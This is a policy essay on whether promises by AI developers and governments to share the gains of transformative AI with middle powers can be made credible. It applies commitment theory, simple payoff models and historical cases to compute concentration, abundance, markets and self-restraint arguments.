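# The credibility of promises to share the gains of transformative AI

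## What is promised, who promises it and to whom

Artificial intelligence may make a few companies, and the countries that host them, much richer and more powerful than everyone else. Some of those companies and governments have promised to share the gains. The first principle in OpenAI's 2018 charter is "broadly distributed benefits". Google DeepMind says its mission is to ensure that AI "benefits everyone". China made "shared benefits" one of the three basic principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2024 the United States pledged $100 million to widen access to AI and build skills in developing countries. These examples come from *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

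A promise to share the gains of transformative AI is fairly easy to believe while the promiser still needs customers, allies and suppliers abroad, but harder to believe for the period when it would matter most, after the promiser has become rich and strong enough to do without them.

The more ambitious promises concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) draws the same comparison. It opens with the period in which industrialising nations pulled away from the rest of the world, and it names American dominance in AI as the administration's aim and technology exports as one way to achieve it.

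### Why the gains may gather in one country

The simplest measure of who leads is compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts it at 78% of new compute for the first half of 2026. China has a larger share of the number of chips, about 18%, but its chips are weaker.

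Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's actual total. America's allies have little. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute below 5% and reports that no major AI chip cluster is publicly known to be operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

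Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, describes two ways a country could turn chips into wealth and power. First, more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and, as AI learns to do research, employ more AI researchers. Research does not divide neatly among parallel workers, so Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory's 3.5-fold compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast. Second, if both countries had equally good models, the one with nine times the compute could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces. Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American models are only six to nine months ahead. The American lead in compute could lengthen that gap.

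Faster growth would also make a leading country richer relative to one that stayed the same number of years behind. Suppose one country runs five years behind another. If both economies grow at 3% a year, the leader is about 16% richer. If both grow at 30%, it is nearly four times as rich. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that if growth kept accelerating for long enough, the leading country could produce more than 99% of the world's output. The post is openly speculative and concludes that a country would reach that share only by trying hard.

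Markets could spread the gains even if no one promises to share them. By January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and Dennis and colleagues accept that deliberate sharing may be unnecessary. But being able to buy a product does not give a country a share of the profit. Poorer countries may also lose exports, because AI that replaces labour would erode their advantage in labour-intensive work.

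### An advantage that others need only fear

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can secure the outcomes it wants against all others and keep that position. Many analysts doubt that AI could give anyone such a lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, point out that the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold.

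On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani called nuclear deterrence a key check on what even a technologically very powerful state can impose on weaker ones. Nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target, and according to host Luisa Rodriguez's summary of the interview, even a strike that AI had made 95% effective would be a huge gamble. Pimpale (2026) argues instead, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, that a large enough lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation.

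For a country relying on a promise to share, this dispute matters less than one might expect. Nuclear weapons deter attack, but no government could believably threaten to use them over an unpaid dividend or a cancelled subscription, and Japan, South Korea and Canada have none of their own. A promiser could get away with breaking its word to these countries long before it could dominate the world.

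Fear of a decisive advantage can also do harm by itself. Patell and Guest worry that a rival who expected the United States to gain one might consider preventive war, even if the expectation was wrong. Similarly, the policy researcher Michel Justen argues in *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) that governments may refuse deals they would otherwise have wanted if they come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the United States could soon abandon its commitments with few consequences.

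### The recipients

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. For AI, the useful definition is a state with substantial wealth and influence that does not lead in frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada are examples. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) define middle powers by their position in the AI economy, regardless of their level of development, so their sample also includes Kenya and Nigeria. According to the paper, each country in the sample must govern models built elsewhere by companies "it cannot license or tax".

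Much of the interest in promises arises because some governments cannot tax an AI company's profits and so depend on its generosity for a share. Their countries may absorb the disruption from AI while capturing few of its gains, which is what the analyst Anton Leicht, cited by Schwab and colleagues, expects for countries without a frontier developer.

### What is on offer

Dennis and colleagues say a promiser could share the resources that go into making AI, access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn. They count company shares as money, but ownership differs from cash payments because an owner's claim does not depend on a new decision to pay each year. Justen adds "seats at the table", or a part in decisions about how to develop and use AI, and military protection, which a state could offer alongside any of the others.

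| Offer | From a developer | From a state | If the promiser changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A share of profits above a very high threshold (a windfall clause) | Aid, or part of the tax revenue from AI | The recipient keeps past payments and gets no more |
| Access to models | Lower prices in poorer countries | Monitored use of models not on public sale | Online access can end at once |
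| Chips and know-how | Cheap cloud computing, data, training | Export permits, shared computing centres | The recipient keeps its skills and any chips on its own soil, and loses what it rents |
| Ownership | Shares in the company | A stake in a fund that holds AI companies' shares | The recipient keeps its title, for what the promiser's courts will make of it |
| A say in decisions | A part in testing new models | A vote or veto on development and release | The recipient keeps as much say as it can enforce |

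Who makes the promise also matters. A developer can give away its own profits, but it can send chips and models abroad only as far as its government permits. A government can allow those exports, but the models belong to companies. Justen concedes that the gains may stay with firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, leaving the US government with little to bargain with beyond higher tax receipts. If a middle power has a promise from only the developer or only the government, the other may be able to stop it from being kept.

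Justen also distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, the distinction that matters most for the recipient. Benefit sharing gives others money, services or access derived from AI without much changing who holds power. For example, the recipient might use an American model over a monitored online connection, where the American side can watch what the recipient does and switch the model off. Power sharing gives others technology, ownership or decision rights that do change the balance of power. For example, the recipient might be given a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model without asking permission.

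The line between sharing benefits and sharing power is blurry, as Justen says. Money is the standard case of a benefit, but a very lucrative financial stake that the giver could never take back begins to look like a transfer of power. A state with such a large income could spend it on chips, researchers or weapons, and the promiser could not steer it by threatening to stop payment. A small yearly grant would not give a state that power. Context can also reduce how much power is transferred. For example, model weights would be worth rather little to a country with no large cluster to run them on.

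Some definitions of benefit sharing include limits on it. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on redistributing economic gains, transferring technology, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. There are good safety reasons for the third, but it also gives a promiser a respectable justification for withholding the systems that would make a recipient independent.

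### What the promiser will still want after it has won

A promiser's motive today is a clue to its conduct later. Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing.

One reason to share the gains is development. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could raise incomes and improve services where they live, or the money it makes could pay for others to do so. The same reason applies to workers whose jobs AI takes over. It would still apply after a promiser won the AI race, because there would still be poor people and the promiser, now much richer, could help them at a smaller sacrifice. But whether they got that help would depend on whether the people then in charge cared.

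Technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms, is a more awkward aim for a leader, because promoting it means making others less dependent on the leader and so giving up part of its lead. United Nations bodies and the recipients have more reason to promote it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a broken promise could even set this aim back, because a country that had planned around the benefits might end up more vulnerable than before if the giver withdrew them.

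A promiser may also have geopolitical aims. It may offer a share of the gains in return for support for its safety standards, restraint from countries that might otherwise join the race, better common defences, or diplomatic partnership. The United States, for example, has needed Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to make its controls on chip exports to China work, which gives it a solid reason to treat them well at present. Geopolitical motives are also the most likely to lapse, because a state without a serious rival does not have to compete for partners, and once a race is over there is no need to offer countries anything to stay out of it.

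Even a dominant state would still have some self-interested reasons to share. Pandemics and cyberattacks cross borders, so it would want its neighbours to have good defences. Dennis and colleagues also suggest that a dominant United States might share with competitors on restricted terms, to reassure them that their basic interests were safe. That reason holds as long as a competitor can still do harm, and it applies much more to China than to Canada.

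Most promisers probably have mixed motives, and phrases like "shared benefits" fit all of them. For now, the motive a middle power can rely on most is the promiser's self-interest, but a decisive win would weaken that motive the most.

### Citizens and foreigners

Public talk about sharing the gains of AI often fails to distinguish a promise to a country's own people from a promise to everyone else. Phrases such as "broadly distributed" could refer to either. If the United States taxed AI profits heavily and paid every American a yearly dividend, it would spread the gains among hundreds of millions of people, but Koreans would get nothing. Evidence that a government intends to look after its own displaced workers is therefore poor evidence that it will look after workers in other countries. It may even be a reason to expect less help for them, since both groups have to draw on the same money.

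The two groups also differ in what they can do about a broken promise. Citizens can vote a government out, but foreigners would need those citizens to do it for them. Patell and Guest find it unclear that American voters would want to punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Voters might have more sympathy for allies, but that sympathy would be too unreliable for a Japanese or British government to base its economic plans on.

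Foreigners have leverage now because the promiser needs them for markets, parts of the chip supply chain and diplomatic support. But the most important promises come due when the promiser may no longer need foreigners. What would make those promises binding then?

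## When a promise is credible, and how a growing lead weakens it

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the promiser will still have reason to keep it, or will be unable to break it, when it comes due. A promise can be sincere when made and still fail this standard. The theory comes from work on bargaining, economic policy and war, and it applies to AI with few changes.

### The commitment problem

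Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that bargainers are often stronger when they can bind themselves. A company, for example, benefits from the legal "right" to be sued, because without it nobody would lend the company money or sign a contract with it.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a well-meaning government has trouble keeping to its plans, a problem economists call time inconsistency. For example, a government promises patents to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. Inventors who foresee this will not bother inventing.

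North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that lenders distrusted the English Crown while it could change the terms of its loans. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its agreements, and lenders lent freely.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, applied the idea to states whose relative strength is changing. A rising state cannot commit to not using its future strength in later bargaining, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now, even if each side understands the other's motives perfectly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. If power shifts far and fast enough, the side that was weak when it made a promise is certain to want to break it once it is strong.

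In all these cases one side acts early, by lending, inventing or holding back from an attack, and the other has to keep its promise later, when it already has what it wanted. The remedy is to reduce in advance either the promiser's gain from breaking its word or its ability to break it. A middle power that enforces American export controls today in return for a share of AI income in the 2030s is in the same position as the Crown's lenders. It cannot go to war over the money, but it can withhold cooperation while the promiser still needs it, which is its equivalent of Fearon's early war.

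### A simple model

Suppose sharing costs the promiser *s* a year. If the promiser stops sharing, it saves *s* this year and every year after. But from next year on it loses *L* a year, because other countries buy less from it, stop helping with its export controls or refuse it new agreements. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the promiser gives next year relative to this one.

Added up over all future years, stopping saves *s*/(1 − *d*) and costs *dL*/(1 − *d*). The promiser therefore keeps its word if

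*s* ≤ *d* × *L*

If *d* = 0.95 and *s* = $100 billion, the promiser keeps paying while *L* is $300 billion, because *d* × *L* is $285 billion, which is more than *s*. If its lead then grows until it no longer needs others and *L* falls to $50 billion, *d* × *L* is $47.5 billion, which is less than *s*, and the promiser stops. Its character, the wording of the promise and the people in charge may not have changed. A promiser that saw the fall coming would stop a year early, because the penalty for breaching in that last year would arrive after *L* had fallen.

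The same promiser would still keep a promise that cost it up to $47.5 billion a year, so a recipient might do better with a modest promise than a large one.

Greater wealth may do little to make the promise more credible. If AI made the promiser's economy ten times larger, $100 billion would be much easier to afford, but affordability is not in the inequality and would matter only through goodwill, which the model leaves out. If the promise were for a percentage of income, *s* would also grow tenfold, to $1 trillion a year, while the loss from offending a few trading partners might not grow at all.

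Powell reaches a similar limit by a different argument. One side can credibly promise at most the whole benefit minus what it could secure by force. Say there are 100 units to divide each year. A state that could secure 60 without an agreement can credibly promise up to 40. If AI raises that 60 to 95, the state can credibly promise only up to 5. Powell had war in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for a state that could secure its 95 by economic means.

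The model treats *L* as a fixed number, but other countries have to impose it. A country that stopped buying the best AI in protest would hurt itself, perhaps more than it hurt the promiser. Schelling observed that a threat has no effect unless the person making it can show they would have a reason to carry it out. Fearon likewise points out that the declining state has its own commitment problem, since its bargaining power would not fall if it could bind itself to resist later demands. So a recipient has to ask whether its own government and others would carry out the punishment.

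### How rulers came to break their word

North and Weingast say a ruler can become credible in two ways, by building a record of responsible behaviour or by accepting constraints that prevent the ruler from breaking commitments. They say rulers have very rarely managed the first, mainly because they kept running short of money.

Their examples show both *L* and *d* falling. Medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts because they expected to borrow again, but several broke their promises to one group of financiers when a more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. Philip IV did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. Keeping promises to the old source had become less valuable, so *L* in the model had dropped. A country whose only leverage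 is one component in the AI supply chain faces a similar danger, because the promiser may learn to make the component at home or buy it elsewhere.

War lowered *d*, because a king who might not survive cared much less about his credit in ten years' time. Rulers often defaulted under the strain of major wars. A fall in *d* matters less when the penalty is large. In the example, if *L* is $300 billion, the promiser keeps paying unless *d* falls below one third, but if *L* is $110 billion, a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 is enough to make it stop. A government that believed it was in a race for national survival might easily become that impatient.

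The English case is the hopeful one. In 1604–05 the Crown took a forced loan of £111,891, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. Between 1688 and 1697, government borrowing rose more than tenfold, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders had come to trust the government to repay. Historians dispute how much of this was due to the Glorious Revolution. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) reports critics' objections that the most important reforms came gradually beforehand, and that neither interest rates nor the protection of property improved sharply afterwards. The article itself proposes that different constitutional reforms were the important ones.

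Even on North and Weingast's account, the English solution does not transfer easily to AI. Parliament guarded the Crown's debts well because it represented wealth holders, who stood to lose if the Crown cheated. Foreign recipients of AI benefits have no seats in the US Congress or on the board of an AI company. Requiring Congress to approve any change to a sharing agreement would slow a president down, but it would not give a veto to anyone who would lose from the change.

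### Costs that prove something and costs that do not

Patell and Guest apply commitment theory to a different promise, an American pledge not to use a decisive strategic advantage to destroy other countries' sovereignty. They distinguish four kinds of cost a state might take on to be believed. The examples in the table adapt these to promises to share.

| Kind of cost | When the promiser bears it | Example | Does it make a later breach more expensive? |
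|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that its leaders would be ashamed to abandon | Yes, by the value of the lost reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A large gift to poorer countries this year | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Running costs of a foreign training centre that it must pay in any case | No |
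| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back by keeping its word | Assets in escrow, which a third party holds and the promiser forfeits by a breach | Yes, by the value of the assets |

Patell and Guest show that a government's willingness to pay large sunk costs is not evidence that it means its promise. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 100 units, and a decisive advantage would be worth 500 units to an aggressive American government and nothing extra to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 100 to avoid the war. The aggressive government would pay up to 600, because peace now also gives it the chance to dominate later. The aggressive government would therefore pay any price that the restrained one would, so the payment does not help a rival tell them apart. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

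A promiser that wants other countries' cooperation during an AI race is in much the same position. An insincere promiser gets the cooperation now and avoids the later payments, so it has at least as much reason as a sincere one to be generous at the start. An early gift is still worth having, but it is weak evidence of what the promiser will do once the race is over. Patell and Guest do allow that early spending could help indirectly, because voters may be angrier about a broken promise if the government has already spent heavily on it.

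Tying hands and reducible costs are better because they change what the promiser will want later. In Patell and Guest's formal model, an aggressive state refrains from exploiting its advantage only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain. This is the same kind of condition as *s* ≤ *d* × *L*, and it is hard to meet when the gain is world domination. Patell and Guest think reputation alone would probably not be enough, although they doubt its value would ever drop to zero, since even a dominant state may prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant.

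They also consider foreclosure guarantees, steps taken now that would make a later breach very hard or impossible as opposed to merely costly.

### Changes in power and changes of heart

Two problems make all of these measures weaker for AI than for ordinary diplomacy. One, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that deters the promiser today may be trivial to it once it is far stronger. Other states normally hold a government to its word through repeated dealings, but a government with a decisive advantage might no longer care about those dealings. A sum that looks enormous now might also look small after AI has transformed the economy. The fall in *L* from $300 billion to $50 billion in the model above represents this problem.

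The other is the type shift problem, which is that the people who hold power, or their aims, may change after the promise is made. For example, a 2023 US presidential order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that this oversight disappeared with a political transition. Officials may also change their minds. No official has ever held as much power as a decisive advantage would give, so their past conduct is a poor guide to how they would use it.

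Patell and Guest calculate that if being overrun would be ten times as bad for a rival as fighting a preventive war, the rival would hold back only while it thought there was at most a one-in-ten chance that a restrained America would turn aggressive. Promises to share carry the same risk over a longer period. If each new four-year government had a 10% chance of repudiating a promise, it would have only a 59% chance of surviving five changes of government.

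Kydland and Prescott explained why even honest, far-sighted successors are a problem. A later government has no reason to consider how expectations of its choices affected decisions that other people made years earlier. Japan may have cooperated in 2027 because it expected a payment in 2037, but by 2037 the cooperation has already happened and the payment is just another budget expense.

### What uncertainty does to a promise

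The argument so far rests on the assumption that everyone knows who will win and by how much. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance is much easier when adversaries are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would want to abuse it. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States gets it if it is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would want to abuse it if it did. The rival then faces a 12.5% risk overall. If it would start a war only at a risk above 10%, the United States would need to reduce only the last probability, from 50% to 40%, which a few modest measures might achieve. Reassurance also may not have to last forever, since the rival may expect to catch up.

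*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. But the paper also warns that states might risk nuclear war if they could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

This kind of uncertainty is less comforting to a country waiting for a share of the gains. A rival can be satisfied if disaster is unlikely overall, but a recipient has to judge whether the promise would be kept if the promiser did pull far ahead. The chance that this will never happen doesn't make the promise more reliable if it does.

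Uncertainty also gives possible winners a reason to bind themselves early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that, before the race is decided, the United States and China could agree that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but a side that has already won has no reason to sign.

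Middle powers cannot offer quite the same bargain, because they have little chance of winning and so no winnings to pledge. They have to trade what the leaders need from them now. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that when humans bargain with AI systems, the terms of a commitment device are also bargained over and reflect each side's strength at the time, so the weaker side should settle them while it still has leverage. For a middle power, that means getting the promise secured before the leaders pull ahead. Fearon mentions one form this could take, in which a rising state finds it worthwhile to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength because doing so makes others willing to let it rise. With AI, this would mean sharing power, which a leader would give up much less readily than money.

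### Refraining from attack and continuing to pay

Patell and Guest analyze abstaining from attack, whereas sharing gains means continuing to pay. This difference affects how much of their analysis applies to sharing.

Sharing is easier to verify than restraint. A recipient can look at its bank account or try to log in to a model. To trust a promise of restraint, a rival would have to satisfy itself that the United States had no secret AI system or weapon capable of a first strike. A state also has less to gain from breaking a promise to share. It would save only the cost of sharing, while breaking a promise of restraint might give it control of the world. A much smaller penalty could therefore be enough to deter cheating on a promise to share.

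However, a promise to pay is easier to break than a promise not to attack. An attack requires orders, weapons and people willing to use them, and it may fail. A government can stop paying just by leaving an item out of its budget. It can also pay late, pay less, or count existing aid towards the total, and each step may seem too minor to justify retaliation.

Regular payment lets the parties break a large bargain into small pieces, a safeguard Schelling recommended. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each may fear paying first. If they alternate small contributions, neither ever risks more than one of them. But this protects a recipient only if both sides deliver at the same pace. If middle powers cooperate in the 2020s and the leader pays in the 2030s, splitting the leader's payments into instalments does not protect them. The leader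 would have to start sharing now, while the middle powers still have cooperation to withhold.

### Four tests for a promise

These arguments suggest four questions to ask of any promise to share the gains of AI.

1. What exactly does the promiser owe? In 1950 the agency that ran American aid to Europe announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies. Schelling notes that it had not settled the base figures, so nobody could tell afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan was not believable. A promise of "broad benefits" has the same defect.

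2. Who can check? A promise to do something "as much as possible" is hard to verify because results also depend on other things. Schelling's advice is to define the bargain by something observable, even if it is only a stand-in for what the parties care about. For AI this might be dollars paid or hours of computing delivered. It is better still if the recipient can measure them without relying on the promiser's own figures.

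3. What does the promiser lose by breaking its word? The answer should be something that would otherwise have stayed in its hands, such as sales, cooperation, assets or office. Money it has already spent does not count. If the loss depends on other countries imposing a penalty, they must also be willing to bear the cost of doing so.

4. Does that loss survive the promiser's lead? In the worked example, the promise passed the third test while the loss was $300 billion a year, and it failed the fourth when the loss fell to $50 billion.

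## Whether a dominant power would share without being bound

A dominant power might keep its promise to share even if nothing forced it to. AI could make sharing so cheap that ordinary generosity would be enough, markets could spread the gains without anyone deciding to share them, or the leading state could find it wise to limit its own power. If any of these arguments holds, a country like Japan or Canada can worry less about whether a promise is enforceable.

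### Abundance

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, a post on a widely read blog, gives a clear version of the abundance argument. It has three premises:

1. AI makes the economy grow 100-fold, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, or a million-fold, on the scale of colonising the solar system.
2. After that much growth, a tiny share of all wealth would keep everyone as well off as they are now: 1% in the first case and 0.0001% in the second.
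3. Somebody will give that share away.

If the first premise is wrong, there is less to share, but the leader probably also still needs other countries.

The second premise depends heavily on how much growth there is. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, at about $126 trillion for 2026. Suppose a leading country came to produce ten times that and gave away 1%. The gift would be $12.6 trillion a year, or nearly $1,600 for each of the roughly 8 billion people elsewhere. That would transform the lives of people in extreme poverty, but it is only about a tenth of today's average world income and would add little to a typical Korean or British income. To give everyone else an income equal to today's average, the leader would have to give away 10% of its output after tenfold growth, or 1% after hundredfold growth.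 At 30% growth a year, tenfold growth would take about nine years and hundredfold growth about eighteen. The post itself warns that people whose work AI takes over early may have a very bad time before the growth arrives, and the same could happen to countries.

The third premise is much weaker for foreigners than for Americans. The post is a reply to well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear ending up in a permanent underclass. It notes that Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, but nearly all of that money stays in the United States. Rich countries give well under 1% of their income in foreign aid.

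Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* predicts that people who get rich from AI will be charitable, and cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. But a personal pledge covers only what one person owns, and no foreign government can enforce it. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that there may be less redistribution in the future than there is now.

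People have also refused to share things when sharing would have cost them very little. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The forceps could have saved mothers and babies everywhere, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations because secrecy was good for business. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let rival carmakers use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties. The belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

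Volvo gave up some income when it opened its seat belt patent to other carmakers. The Chamberlen family kept their obstetric forceps secret, and sharing them would have meant giving up what set the family apart from every other practitioner. An AI leader that hands out money makes a sacrifice more like Volvo's, but handing out the weights of its best model would mean giving up what sets it apart, as it would have for the Chamberlens. Abundance does not make that easier.

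Some things stay scarce however much the economy grows. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that abundance is finite even after a very sharp takeoff, so someone still has to allocate it. Energy and chips that serve foreigners cannot also serve the leader's own expansion. A dollar that earns 30% a year becomes nearly $14 in ten years, so a leader that wants to grow quickly gives up much more than a dollar by giving one away. Status and leverage are relative, so growth cannot give everyone more of them. A gift as large as $12.6 trillion a year would also shift some leverage to the countries that received it.

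A sense of duty might overcome these reasons for holding back, but probably not equally for every country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their five arguments rests on human rights, and they concede that it loses its force once people's basic needs are met. A dominant power that shared only on human rights grounds would help poor countries such as Malawi long before rich ones such as South Korea.

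### Markets

Generosity may be unnecessary if trade spreads the gains. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought offers two premises that, if both are true, imply that countries outside the United States would get a large part of the value AI creates.

The argument that access to frontier AI would keep middle powers economically relevant has two premises. The first is that AI companies keep only a little of the value AI creates. AI needs complementary inputs to be useful, such as factories, manual labour, expert know-how, supplier relationships and trusted brands, and the owners of these inputs take a share. Makers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small fraction of the benefit, and competition between AI companies may push prices down. The second premise is that most of the complementary inputs are outside the United States, so most of the value should arise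 there too. Davidson calls the first premise optimistic and says only that access "might be sufficient".

History supports the first premise. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of research by the economist William Nordhaus, reports that innovators in American business since the Second World War have captured about 2.2% of the surplus from their innovations. Their share began at about 7% and fell as their advantage wore off. Investors have sometimes expected far more. By one of Nordhaus's calculations, the rise in the value of "new economy" companies between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if those companies could keep 90% of the surplus.

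Evidence on the second premise is mixed so far. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) finds that demand for AI is helping the economies of countries in the technology supply chain. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, grew 8.7% in 2025, compared with 1.3% in the UK and 1.2% in Japan. But South Korea, a leading maker of memory chips, grew only 1.0%. By October the IMF was warning that the AI boom was widening economic divides, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026).

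If American AI companies keep a share *a* of the surplus, and foreigners own a share *f* of the complementary inputs, then foreigners receive (1 − *a*) × *f* of the surplus. The invented figures below show how quickly that share can shrink.

| Situation | AI companies keep | Complementary inputs that belong to foreigners | Foreigners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several competing sellers, inputs mostly abroad | 10% | 70% | 63% |
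| One dominant seller | 80% | 70% | 14% |
| Robots in America replace foreign factories and workers | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Both changes at once | 80% | 20% | 4% |

Nordhaus's average comes from an economy in which rivals copied inventions and patents ran out. A developer whose models help it build better models might not lose its advantage that way. If it also had no serious competitor, it could charge customers nearly everything the model was worth to them.

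Foreigners could also lose the inputs without any robots. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, interviewed by 80,000 Hours in June 2026, expects highly automated factories to be rare and valuable, because building one may be almost as hard as building the AI model that runs it. That would benefit Germany, Japan and South Korea, but Leicht warns that American investors understand this better than the present owners do. A family that thinks its manufacturing company is worth a few hundred million dollars might sell it for a few billion, and the country would lose what would have been its stake in the AI economy. The profits would go to America even if the factory stayed in Germany. If old plants are too hard to connect to AI, American companies may build new ones at home.

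Both of Davidson's premises also assume that foreigners can buy the best AI. If the American government or a developer withholds it, companies abroad can't combine it with their factories, and American competitors that have it can take their customers. Davidson treats securing access as the hardest part of the plan and asks what the UK could realistically do if the United States refused. The second premise has already failed in Davidson's default scenario, in which the United States produces 99% of world output.

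The market argument is strongest for the next few years, while several companies compete and most of the world's factories are outside America. Leicht notes that if a new product takes 24 months to reach the market, a delay of a few months in learning how to make it matters little. That delay could matter much more as manufacturing becomes automated and faster.

### Self-restraint

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry makes the best-known case that a dominant state will limit itself. *After Victory* (2001) examines the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The winner of such a war can dominate other states, leave them to themselves, or build an order that they will accept. Ikenberry argues that building an order often serves the winner best in the long run, because its lead will fade and coercing everyone takes a lot of resources. So the winner accepts rules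 and joint institutions that limit how it uses its power now, and in return weaker states accept an order that will still favour the winner after its power declines. Once governments, companies and armies have organised themselves around the institutions, they become hard to leave.

Ikenberry thinks democracies can promise restraint more credibly, because foreigners can anticipate their decisions and argue with them. He also thinks a bigger gap in power makes a bargain over restraint more attractive, since the winner has more of it to offer and weaker states have more reason to want it. If that were true of AI, a growing lead could make sharing more likely, the opposite of what the simple model of promise-keeping implies.

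Realist critics such as Randall Schweller replied that American power and the Soviet threat did more than institutional restraint to hold the post-war order together. Ikenberry could answer that NATO outlived the Soviet Union. But the institutions have not held the United States back when it cared enough. It invaded Iraq in 2003 without UN Security Council authorisation, and it blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case.

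Even if Ikenberry is right about 1945, his argument applies only to a winner that expects to decline and would find it hard to coerce others. The United States wanted allies, bases and markets against a dangerous rival, which was also a motive for the Marshall Plan. A leader in AI might expect its advantage to keep growing, and so see no need to insure against future weakness. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a country could use a temporary technological lead to seize resources in space and make its material superiority permanent. If AI systems could also do the work of soldiers, police and foreign suppliers, the leader would depend much less on anyone's consent.

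Davidson offers an AI version of Ikenberry's bargain, and it has the same difficulty. The United States might agree never to attack middle powers because it could still get as rich as it liked, and in return other countries would cooperate economically, leave its data centres alone and refrain from nuclear threats. The bargain depends on those countries still being able to withhold each of these things. Davidson therefore urges middle powers to press constantly for such limits on the United States, because their leverage falls as the American lead grows.

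Ikenberry's reasoning applies to a leader that is unsure how long its lead will last, as the United States is today. But such a leader protects its future by binding itself, so the argument gives middle powers a reason to ask for strong institutions now and little reason to go without them.

### Domestic checks

Perhaps the leading country's own citizens, courts and companies would make it treat others decently. American AI companies, for example, want foreign customers and would lobby against export bans that cost them sales. This is a real protection while the companies are free from government control. But MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, expect a government to take control, or threaten to, once it is clear that a company is becoming extremely powerful.

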